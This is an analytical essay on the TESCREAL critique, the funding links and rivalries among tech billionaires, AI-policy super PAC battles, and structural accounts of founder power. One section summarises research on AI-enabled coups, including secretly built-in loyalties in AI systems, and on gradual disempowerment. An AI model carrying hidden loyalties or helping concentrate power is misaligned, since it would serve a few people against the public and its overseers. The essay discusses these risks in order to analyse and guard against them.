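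The acronym TESCREAL soon entered the argument about tech billionaires. In 2023, Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* used it to explain Silicon Valley's turn to the right. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, apparently to mock his critics. Durán hosted Torres on his podcast for The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, which described tech billionaires as building a cult. In Britain, Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relied on Torres to explain what the "titans of tech" believe. *Technofascism*, a 2026 blog essay, wrote of "TESCREAL billionaires" who regard democratic institutions as a liability, but it quoted no effective altruist or AI safety researcher expressing that view. Scholars use the acronym too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on it to argue that the humanity AI safety is meant to save does not really include Black people.

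### Objections to the bundle

*Against TESCREALISM*, a 2023 blog post by an effective altruist, objects that a critic can discredit any view by grouping it with bad ones. For example, someone could group democracy with fascism and communism, as Yarvin did, call the group "demotism", and blame democracy for the victims of the other two. The post also denies that an idea is discredited by its supporters' other views. The influential liberal philosopher John Rawls had some sympathy for eugenics, and nobody rejects his theory of justice for that reason.

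This answers the argument from ancestry well, but not the charge that the prejudices survive, which depends on what people in these communities think now. Bostrom's thirty-year-old email is evidence only of his own views. Some members of these communities openly defend "liberal eugenics", in which parents may choose among embryos and the state forces nobody. Using "eugenics" for both this and forced sterilization hides the difference in coercion, which most people would care about. Showing that racism is "pervasive", as the paper claims, would require comparing these communities with similar ones.

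James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL approach a conspiracy framework in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is a left-wing transhumanist, and both say they share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym hides, and that the left needs its own ideas about future technology. They made the same case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

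Conspiracy theories usually involve secret coordination, so the label doesn't fit Gebru and Torres's paper, which describes ideas that spread openly through books, mailing lists and conferences. It comes closer to fitting some of Torres's journalism. *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (Truthdig, 2023) describes a movement backed by tens of billions of dollars and "infiltrating" foreign policy circles and the United Nations. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied that every social movement lobbies governments, raises money and talks to journalists.

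The most useful criticism is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that AI will decide the future, that human minds are nothing special, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider can learn from the comparison, but it doesn't show that the two parties are secretly one.

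Brennan also complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Torres has since written that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals are not TESCREALists. The definitions are still a problem. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition would include people who have ties to the ideologies but don't endorse them.

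### The overlaps are real

Defenders of the TESCREAL acronym answer, correctly, that the overlaps of people, money and ideas are documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew each other from the Extropian movement and fit nearly every movement the acronym names. Thiel gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's research institute. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded and which later called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* cites as part of its evidence. Musk shared a 2003 essay by Bostrom with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written."

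The same people also helped start the AI race. Thiel's firm and Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. In 2017 Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he got many people interested in general AI and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a terrible mistake.

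Gebru and Torres have a strong case about origins. Between about 2010 and 2021, when few investors took general AI seriously, people who hoped for it or feared it paid for much of the early work. Their case is much weaker for the present. Most of the big companies' AI spending in 2026 came from businesses whose heads are not on the paper's list of billionaires. Zuckerberg, who had long made light of warnings about AI, set up a "superintelligence" laboratory at Meta in 2025. Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but calls the ideologies "no less integral". These companies would probably keep spending even if every longtermist gave up longtermism.

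### Is the warning a trick?

Some critics make a separate claim, that big companies talk about AI catastrophe for their own benefit. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products and avoid responsibility for them. On the right, Vance told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that chief executives were stressing the dangers of AI, and that hurried rules would help established companies rather than consumers. He repeated the warning in Paris in February 2025, as vice president. Cruz has argued along similar lines. Andreessen had made a similar argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition, and chief executives who wanted regulation to the bootleggers who profited from it.

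Most leaders of Big Tech have dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, which is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction serves their companies. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Bezos called it "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about general AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang compared AI with a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had plainly said that AI could end humanity. According to *Genius Makers*, a history of the field by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 partly to persuade him to stop saying it, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to get the wrong impression.

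The warnings came mostly from the heads of specialist AI companies, above all Altman. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June he joked that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he did not expect extinction and added, "I think it's going to be great", and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. He stopped giving the warnings when he was raising the most money, which counts against the idea that he invented the danger to attract investment, though a cynic could answer that by then he no longer needed the warnings.

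The theory that companies want regulation to shut out competitors has some support. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, a requirement that large companies could meet more easily than small ones. But around the same time OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Cruz, who chaired that committee, sided with the companies in wanting less regulation and was soon trying to save the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

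Some of the people who warn about AI have little to gain by doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, another of the most cited scientists in the field, is an academic. They could be wrong, but the claim that the warnings are a corporate trick does not explain why they believe them.

The remaining version of the charge is that apocalyptic talk distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, bad working conditions and pollution. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments published in 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about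 catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

That result is about public opinion, and companies' priorities may differ. *Whose Safety?* examines leading AI developers' frameworks for handling severe risks and finds that catastrophic harms have shaped them. It notes two exceptions, including Nvidia, whose framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. The distraction argument is therefore plausible inside companies, where safety teams have limited staff and someone must choose what they test for, but this does not mean that the people worried about catastrophe are pretending.

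### Who pays for which side

People who share longtermist premises can still disagree about AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can lead to criticism of AI as a danger to humanity's survival, or to the belief that humanity needs general AI for its long-term future. If humanity could last another billion years, one percentage point of that is 10 million years, so it would be worth waiting up to 10 million years to lower the chance of extinction by one point. Bostrom reached this conclusion in the essay that Musk shared. A longtermist can still favor speed if he thinks that a delay would not reduce the risk, or that a worse rival would build the technology first.

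Andreessen's argument for developing AI quickly is not really longtermist, although *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it that. The deaths he wants AI to prevent are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and most of the victims would be people alive today. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism either. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think about the distant future. Even a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Brennan makes the same point more generally, saying that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts.

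The billionaires have taken opposite sides on AI safety. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's institute, but in his lectures he likened Yudkowsky to the Antichrist. In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the slogans he blames for demoralizing society. His firm opposed SB 1047 and helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, while AI safety supporters funded rival super PACs. Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to elect Democrats, and several hundred million to AI safety through his foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn supported the pause in AI development that Andreessen considers deadly. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* nevertheless lists Thiel, Tallinn and Buterin together as backers of Rationalism.

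In November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Their seats on the board show the movement's reach within the company, which supports the claim of overlap. But they also helped remove one of the supposed bloc's most powerful members, if only for five days.

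The rank and file do not resemble the tech right politically either. *Against TESCREALISM* reports that 72 percent of effective altruists place themselves on the left or center left. The post also objects to Troy counting Bankman-Fried among the voices merging with the right, because Bankman-Fried had given millions to Democrats. Bankman-Fried later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

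On AI policy, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen. Brennan notes that Torres favors a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt it, enforced if necessary by strikes on data centers, which Torres considers reckless. They disagree sharply about why to stop and what sacrifices that might require, but Andreessen does not want to stop at all. DAIR highlights Torres's remark that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of the far future, but it is not much help in predicting how the two groups will respond to a bill in Congress.

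AI safety's patrons are still open to the first of the four claims, that founders hold unaccountable power. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Moskovitz's foundation was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Voters chose neither him nor Musk, and critics would surely object if Andreessen funded such fellows. Moskovitz and Tallinn also acquired stakes in Anthropic, which might do better than its competitors under strict rules. But general limits on AI would probably reduce the value of those stakes, so Winters's definition fits the two men less well than it fits a billionaire fighting a wealth tax. Oligarchs in Winters's sense can still quarrel, so the split between these two groups of rich men is a problem only for the claim that they act together.

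### What AI safety writers say about concentrated power

People in AI safety have warned that AI could put a few people in charge of everyone else. Brennan points out that they count as existential risks both extinction and outcomes that would permanently limit humanity's future, such as a dystopia like that of *1984*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised this fear in the company's early years. In September 2017 he emailed Musk and Altman while they were negotiating over who would control the company. He told Musk that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to", and he asked Altman why he so badly wanted to be chief executive. The email became public because Musk sued.

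The most detailed treatment is "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research group with roots in effective altruism. The paper starts from the fact that dictators have always needed other people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can resign or leak. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

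Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others, including an army, then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI capable of advanced hacking and strategic planning, while everybody else had only weaker models. They recommend that developers make their systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no company let a handful of executives use its best systems without oversight.

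"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how institutions could drift away from people's interests without anyone deciding that they should. Governments and companies treat ordinary people reasonably well partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that dependence fades as AI takes over the work. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice charity, lists extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies were a source of this risk, and admitted that it was awkward for him to say so.

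AI safety writers and Cohen start from different literatures, but both worry about private control of systems that other people cannot do without. The AI safety writers say less than Cohen about what particular billionaires want, because they think anyone in that position could be dangerous. They have also paid less attention to the power that founders already have.

Some critics think AI safety's remedies would make the problem worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that restricting powerful models to a handful of trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Thiel's fear of a world government that promises safety is an extreme form of the same objection. If only three companies could get a license, inspectors could watch for dangerous models more easily, but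 three chief executives would control those models. Davidson and his colleagues recognize this tension, so they want several institutions to share access to the most capable systems.

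## Do the founders act together?

Moskovitz and Andreessen fund opposite sides of the argument over AI safety, so technology billionaires as a whole are not one bloc. A smaller group of founders, such as the six men critics name most often, could still act together. That could mean that they agreed on a joint plan, that they influence one another because they move in the same circles, or that they do the same things separately because they have the same interests.

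Joint plans usually leave evidence, and Silicon Valley has had at least one such plan. From about 2005 to 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and a few other companies agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, which helped keep pay down. In emails released in court, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Google's Eric Schmidt about a recruiter, and Schmidt asked a colleague to pass on the policy by word of mouth to avoid a written record. The Justice Department made the companies stop in 2010, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a suit on behalf of about 64,000 workers. Google had also asked Facebook to limit its hiring, but Facebook refused.

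Influence is harder to prove, because people choose friends who already agree with them. Proving it requires showing that people's opinions changed after the contact began, and changed more than those of similar people outside the circle. People can also act in parallel without any contact. The best evidence of this is strangers behaving alike, as rich Americans did when they separately stopped filing tax returns around 1920.

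### The group chats

In the spring of 2020 Sriram Krishnan, who later became a partner at Andreessen's firm, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" for a dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley. Within a year he had started dozens more. The entrepreneur Erik Torenberg founded others, including political ones on the encrypted messaging service Signal. Ben Smith, who spoke to about 20 participants for Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025), called the chats the most important place where Silicon Valley's alliance with the new right formed. Andreessen was the most active member, and one correspondent had the impression that he spent half his life on a hundred chats at once.

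At first the members rarely mentioned Trump. Executives complained about employees who wanted them to endorse Black Lives Matter, and they discussed how to defeat Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney. The discussions about Boudin are the closest thing to a joint political plan in Smith's account. Voters recalled him in June 2022, but many San Franciscans outside the chats also wanted him removed, and Smith doesn't say what the members did to help defeat him.

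The evidence of influence is better. Andreessen joined a group chat called "Everything Is Fine" with liberal writers who had signed a letter in *Harper's* defending open debate. The group fell apart in July 2021, when some of the writers criticized state laws against teaching "critical race theory". The conservative activist Chris Rufo, also a member, told Semafor that he had considered the chats a good way "to radicalize tech elites". In May 2022 Andreessen asked the writer Richard Hanania to assemble a group of "smart right-wing people". Hanania says Andreessen "radicalized over time" and the group became a vehicle for groupthink, so he left in 2023. A friend of Andreessen's says it was Hanania who changed.

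Andreessen's request suggests that he was already moving right and wanted company, so the chats may have followed his opinions as much as they formed them. Rufo has an obvious reason to exaggerate his success. Nobody can check, because the members set messages to disappear, sometimes after 30 seconds, and Smith saw only a few. Of the six men critics usually call tech oligarchs, Smith names only Andreessen as a participant.

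The chats also included opponents. Torenberg's largest political group, Chatham House, had 300 members, among them the Democratic economist Larry Summers and the billionaire Mark Cuban, who spent much of his time in the group arguing with conservatives. In April 2025, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, accused Balaji Srinivasan in the group of "insane CCP thinking" about China. Trump's tariffs had just divided the members, and David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, called the group worthless because its loudest members hated Trump. Three members left, including the crypto billionaire Tyler Winklevoss. In *And then the Russian Apologists Left, Complaining about TDS*, the political blog emptywheel called this split the only real news in the story, since political activists had been organizing in private chats for years.

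Private chats can make people act alike even when nobody has a plan. In March 2023, worried founders and investors messaged one another about Silicon Valley Bank, where many startups kept their cash. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the bank collapsed. Each customer had a good reason to leave once others were leaving, though most would have been better off if everyone had stayed.

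### Colleagues and co-investors

Several founders have known one another since the 1990s or early 2000s. Musk and Thiel merged their startups in 2000 to form the company that became PayPal. Within months Thiel's allies persuaded the board to replace Musk with Thiel while Musk was traveling. The two reconciled enough that Thiel's Founders Fund invested $20 million in SpaceX in 2008, before it had reached orbit. Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer, and Ken Howery, its first finance chief, became Trump's ambassador to Denmark.

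This network explains much about who invests with whom and who got jobs in 2025. It predicts its members' politics poorly, because it also includes Reid Hoffman, the Democratic donor. So having been at PayPal is only weak evidence of a shared program.

Joint investments are stronger evidence, because the partners had to agree on something. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Andreessen's firm contributed $400 million and Larry Ellison $1 billion. Text messages that came out in court show how casual their offers were. Andreessen offered $250 million and told Musk it would take no additional work, and Ellison offered a billion dollars or whatever Musk recommended. The joint purchase gave Musk a platform with great political influence, but the messages don't show that the investors had agreed on what he should do with it.

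Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, comes closer to a joint political plan. Andreessen, Horowitz, Lonsdale and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pooled their money for a purpose they announced. Unlike the hiring agreement of 2005, the plan is public, and federal filings list the donors. But it covers one subject and involves only part of the industry. Meta acted in parallel instead of joining, starting its own super PACs a month later to back state candidates friendly to AI.

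### What a line on a map stands for

The most ambitious attempt to show all these ties at once is *The Authoritarian Stack*, an interactive map led by the Italian economist Francesca Bria, who formerly ran digital policy for the city of Barcelona. Bria says it exposes a system of "privatized control" that runs from doctrine and regulation through capital and infrastructure to industries such as defense. She puts Thiel, Musk, Andreessen and Sacks at the head of this system. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, funded the research. The map covers 245 actors, thousands of connections and $45 billion in financial flows, according to FES's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025).

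A line on the map can stand for a flow of capital, a government contract, an ideological alliance or "institutional capture", and some of these are easier to verify than others. Anyone can check that Thiel gave $15 million to help elect Vance to the Senate. Contracts are also on record, but their stated values can mislead. Bria writes that the Army gave Palantir a $10 billion deal in 2025, but that sum is the most the Army may spend over ten years, and the agreement combined dozens of existing contracts. "Capture" is a conclusion. It may rest on the fact that a former Palantir executive now works at the Pentagon, which doesn't show that he still serves Palantir. An "ideological alliance" is the mapmakers' judgment of what two people believe.

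These lines don't mean that the people they connect have agreed on anything, or are even on speaking terms. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, which would be good reason to draw a line between them, but he has also spent more than two years suing it.

The number of lines is also hard to interpret. The 245 actors form 29,890 possible pairs (245 × 244 ÷ 2), so if "thousands" means 3,000 connections, about a tenth of the pairs are linked. A map of 245 studios, agents and stars in Hollywood might have more links. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the founders are unusually close or simply work in the same industry.

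The map is more useful on ownership. Founders Fund has invested in Palantir, SpaceX and the drone maker Anduril, so a government that buys from all three depends partly on the same investors. A common owner has a motive to coordinate its companies and the means to do it. Bria goes much further, calling the group "ideologically coherent" and saying that it "has a plan, and it is advancing with speed". The doctrines she lists include a form of capitalism whose supporters want private money beyond any government's control, which is hard to reconcile with companies that depend on defense budgets.

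Even the newsletter Disconnect, a harsh critic of the industry, treats the row between Lonsdale and Srinivasan as a conflict between defense companies and the network-state movement. It opposes both and suggests that the network state could be a hedge, letting the billionaires retreat to their own zones if they fail to capture the government. Some investors may well think like this. But if the founders' disagreements are read as hedging, then both agreement and disagreement count as proof of a bloc, and no evidence could count against it.

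### Visas and lawsuits

People often cite the visa quarrel of December 2024 as proof of division. It began when Trump picked Krishnan, the organizer of the group chats, to advise him on AI. Krishnan wanted more skilled immigration, which the right-wing activist Laura Loomer called "not America First policy" (Price 2024, *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate*, Associated Press). Sacks, Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy defended foreign engineers and the H-1B visas many of them use. Trump sided with the technologists, according to *The DOGE Bros Win a Battle Against the MAGA Faithful* (Walsh 2024).

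The founders were all on the same side of this quarrel, which divided Trump's supporters. They wanted what Zuckerberg's Fwd.us had wanted in 2013, again because their companies hire engineers. Their victory lasted only until September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is much better evidence of division. He left its board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo its for-profit structure, remove Altman and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case. OPB's *Jury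 sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) called the dispute a "bitter falling-out between the two Silicon Valley titans".

The court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal and wrote that the only question was when they had stolen the charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His company xAI had also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported the appeal a month later.

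Other founders chose sides by business interest. Meta asked California's attorney general in December 2024 to block OpenAI's restructuring. Two months later Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI said in a court filing that he had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance it. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. Two competitors discussing a deal against a third looks more like bargaining between rivals than the action of a bloc.

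Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic get on no better. In April 2026 the technology columnist John Herrman described how hostile the leaders of the AI companies are to one another. At a summit in New Delhi that February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the executives on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, did not join hands with each other.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

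That June the two camps spent heavily against each other in a Democratic primary for the House seat covering midtown and upper Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the New York law that makes large AI developers report on their safeguards against catastrophes. Bores, a former computer engineer, once worked at Palantir and says he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the modified version that became law, and it still set out to defeat him.

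Groups partly funded by Anthropic then backed Bores, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The main one was Public First, run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, who was also a candidate, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't.

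Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Schlossberg came a distant third. Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. He told the AI companies in his victory speech that "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", as Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported. News reports gave different totals for the spending, including NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*:

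| Source | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Newsday, before the vote | More than $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge | $7.6 million |
| NOTUS, after the vote | About $13 million | About $8 million |
| Rogelberg, three days after the vote | $19 million | $8 million |

The sources agree on Leading the Future's spending, which rose slightly in the last days. They differ on the spending for Bores mainly because NOTUS counts only the Public First network, while Rogelberg includes every super PAC that supported Bores because of AI safety. Larsen's money probably explains part of the $6 million gap. With the larger figure, the total is $27 million, more than half of what AI super PACs had spent on all the year's elections up to then. Adding Bloomberg's money brings it to $37 million for one primary.

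Both sides had donors from outside Anthropic and OpenAI, so "Anthropic against OpenAI" is too simple a description of who paid. Carson told Newsday that Public First had raised $30 million from nonprofit groups before Anthropic gave it $20 million, so the company supplied about 40 percent of that money. The other side's donors included Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, and Andreessen and Lonsdale, who don't work there.

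Neither camp got much for its money. Leading the Future beat Bores, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wants to pause the building of data centers. Carson had said before the vote that he would "win either way". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin was on Bores's side, and $19 million of advertising in his favor must have helped too. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks both camps were really trying to show other politicians what happens to lawmakers who regulate AI. Rogelberg wrote that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending on 35 elections nationwide.

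Defenders of the claim that the founders act together could say that Amodei was never on their list of oligarchs, so his opposition doesn't divide the men who are. But Larsen's spending shows how quickly the sides change. Ripple, which he co-founded, helped Andreessen's firm fund Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, yet he paid to defeat Andreessen's campaign on AI.

### Criticism and conspiracy theory

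Several critics have compared the oligarchy framing to a conspiracy theory. In *Separating the Wheat From the Chaff*, Chris Hesselbein (2026) of the Politecnico di Milano defines a conspiracy theory neutrally, as one that explains an event by the secret actions of a small group of powerful people who act for their own benefit, often at the public's expense. Such a theory can be true, as it was with the hiring agreement. He thinks that people often use the label to dismiss valid complaints about inequality, and that scholars should ask what complaint lies behind a theory before they debunk it.

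He also explains that people theorize about technology billionaires because researchers find them almost impossible to study. For example, Andreessen and his friends argued in private messages that disappeared, so others have to reconstruct the conversations from memory.

Hesselbein is most suspicious of theories aimed "down", at minorities and other weak groups, and more generous to those aimed "up", at the powerful. Criticism of Musk or Thiel is clearly aimed up. The direction of a theory is a reasonable guide to how much harm it may do, but not to whether it is true. Direction can also mislead, since antisemitic theories have always presented Jews as secretly powerful. Hesselbein says he is not trying to determine whether theories are true, and he deals mostly with theories about science and medicine.

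For the founders, a more useful test is how a critic handles contrary evidence, such as Musk's suit against Altman. The suit doesn't weaken a complaint about concentrated wealth, which never depended on the two men being friends. But a critic who believes the founders share a single plan has to explain it away. Musk spent years on the suit, lost, and exposed his own private emails in the process, which makes it hard to dismiss as theater. Hesselbein makes a related point about scholars who lump all vaccine skeptics together and so imply alliances that don't exist. Critics of the founders can make the same mistake.

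### Rivals who want the same thing

Founders who hate one another can still do harm together. In *The Umbrella Academy of Silicon Valley*, the Palo Alto blogger leeander argues that the founders resemble a dysfunctional family more than a bloc, but adds that "no conspiracy is needed" when one of them has enough money to buy influence.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People in a large group seldom work for their common interest, because each gains little and can leave the effort to others. In a small group, one member may gain so much that he will pay for everything himself. Suppose a tax would cost a founder $1 billion, and that by spending $20 million he could cut its chance of passing by five percentage points. The campaign is worth $50 million to him, so he pays for it, and every other billionaire benefits without a phone call. A voter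 who would have gained $100 from the tax loses $5 on average, which is hardly worth an evening at a meeting. (The numbers are invented.)

Olson's argument fits taxes best, because nearly every founder would pay less under the same law. Even there, self-interest doesn't decide everything, since most of the entrepreneurs who answered the 2017 survey wanted higher taxes on the rich. Musk and Zuckerberg also share an interest in Section 230, which protects both their platforms. On AI the founders' interests diverge. Strict rules might help Anthropic against its competitors and hurt Andreessen's startups, and the companies disagree about whether light regulation harms the public. This is one reason the ban on state AI laws had organized, well-funded opponents, while no billionaire's super PAC opposing the tax cuts in the same bill could match the money in favor.

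If Musk and Zuckerberg agreed on the price of advertising, they could go to prison under American antitrust law. But in 1961 the Supreme Court held, in a case about railroads that had campaigned together against the trucking industry, that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together for legislation, even when they intend the legislation to hurt others.

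## Are individual founders the cause, or the system that produced them?

Olson's reasoning applies to any billionaire, regardless of what he has read or whom he knows. If most of what the founders do follows from their position, the fourth claim, that they are personally the cause, is wrong. Social scientists call this kind of explanation structural because it traces outcomes to laws, markets and institutions instead of the choices of particular people. Much of the case for it comes from writers on the left who dislike the founders.

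### Fordism without Ford

The fullest structural account of a founder is *Muskism: A Guide for the Perplexed* (April 2026), by Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. They model the term on "Fordism", which the German economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld made famous in 1926. In the 1970s a group of French economists, the Regulation School, used "Fordism" for the whole economic order of the mid-twentieth century. They thought every phase of capitalism needs a way of making money and a set of laws and customs that keeps the peace. Under Fordism, factories mass-produced cars and radios, and union contracts and the welfare state helped workers afford them. Henry Ford did not design that order, and he fought the unions until 1941.

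In *Muskism as Fordism*, Slobodian and Tarnoff ask how Musk makes money and what he offers society in return. They say he makes money by fusing his companies with the state, making as much as he can in his own factories, and selling governments and households self-reliance through satellites and batteries, which leaves them reliant on him. Nearly all his wealth is in the stock of his own companies, so he also needs investors to keep believing in enormous promises.

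The evidence is strongest for the state's role in Musk's success. The Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in 2009, when the company might otherwise have failed. SpaceX started in 2002, as the war on terror led the Pentagon to buy more from contractors, and by 2025 it made 95 percent of American orbital launches, according to figures The New Republic quotes from the book. In an interview with Zhang (2026), Slobodian named worry about the climate, the rise of China and the dominance of a few digital companies as other conditions for Musk's success. Musk caused none of them. Slobodian said in Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power* that Musk "is not the cause of these processes" but one of their most visible symptoms. By "these processes" he meant that the United States had spent decades weakening redistribution through taxes, loosening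 the rules for the very rich and giving political spending constitutional protection.

The evidence from Musk's childhood is weaker. Tarnoff told Zhang that Musk's preference for making everything in-house "resonates" with apartheid South Africa, which built its own car plants and nuclear weapons because its government felt surrounded by enemies. But BYD, the Chinese company that has overtaken Tesla in electric cars, also makes its own batteries, and its founder did not grow up in South Africa. This weakens the biographical argument and supports the structural one, since two very different men chose a similar way of manufacturing.

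Slobodian and Tarnoff admit that Musk offers little compared with Fordism. Fordism gave workers rising wages, while Musk offers a "fan contract" in which loyal X subscribers get more attention for their posts and sometimes a share of the revenue. They treat DOGE as a trial run for a Muskist society, which failed when it turned to Social Security. Muskism is much less than Fordism was because it is a way of making money without a settled society around it.

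In *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell asks how much of Muskism depends on Musk himself. Some of Ford's methods spread widely, while others, such as policing his workers' private lives, failed. Farrell suggests looking at companies that resemble Musk's, starting with Palantir and the defense startups that Thiel has funded. Until someone does this in detail, "Muskism" mostly describes one man's companies, and it is hard to say which parts would survive him. The New Republic doubts that anyone can separate the system from Musk's insults and trolling.

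### Too much system or too little

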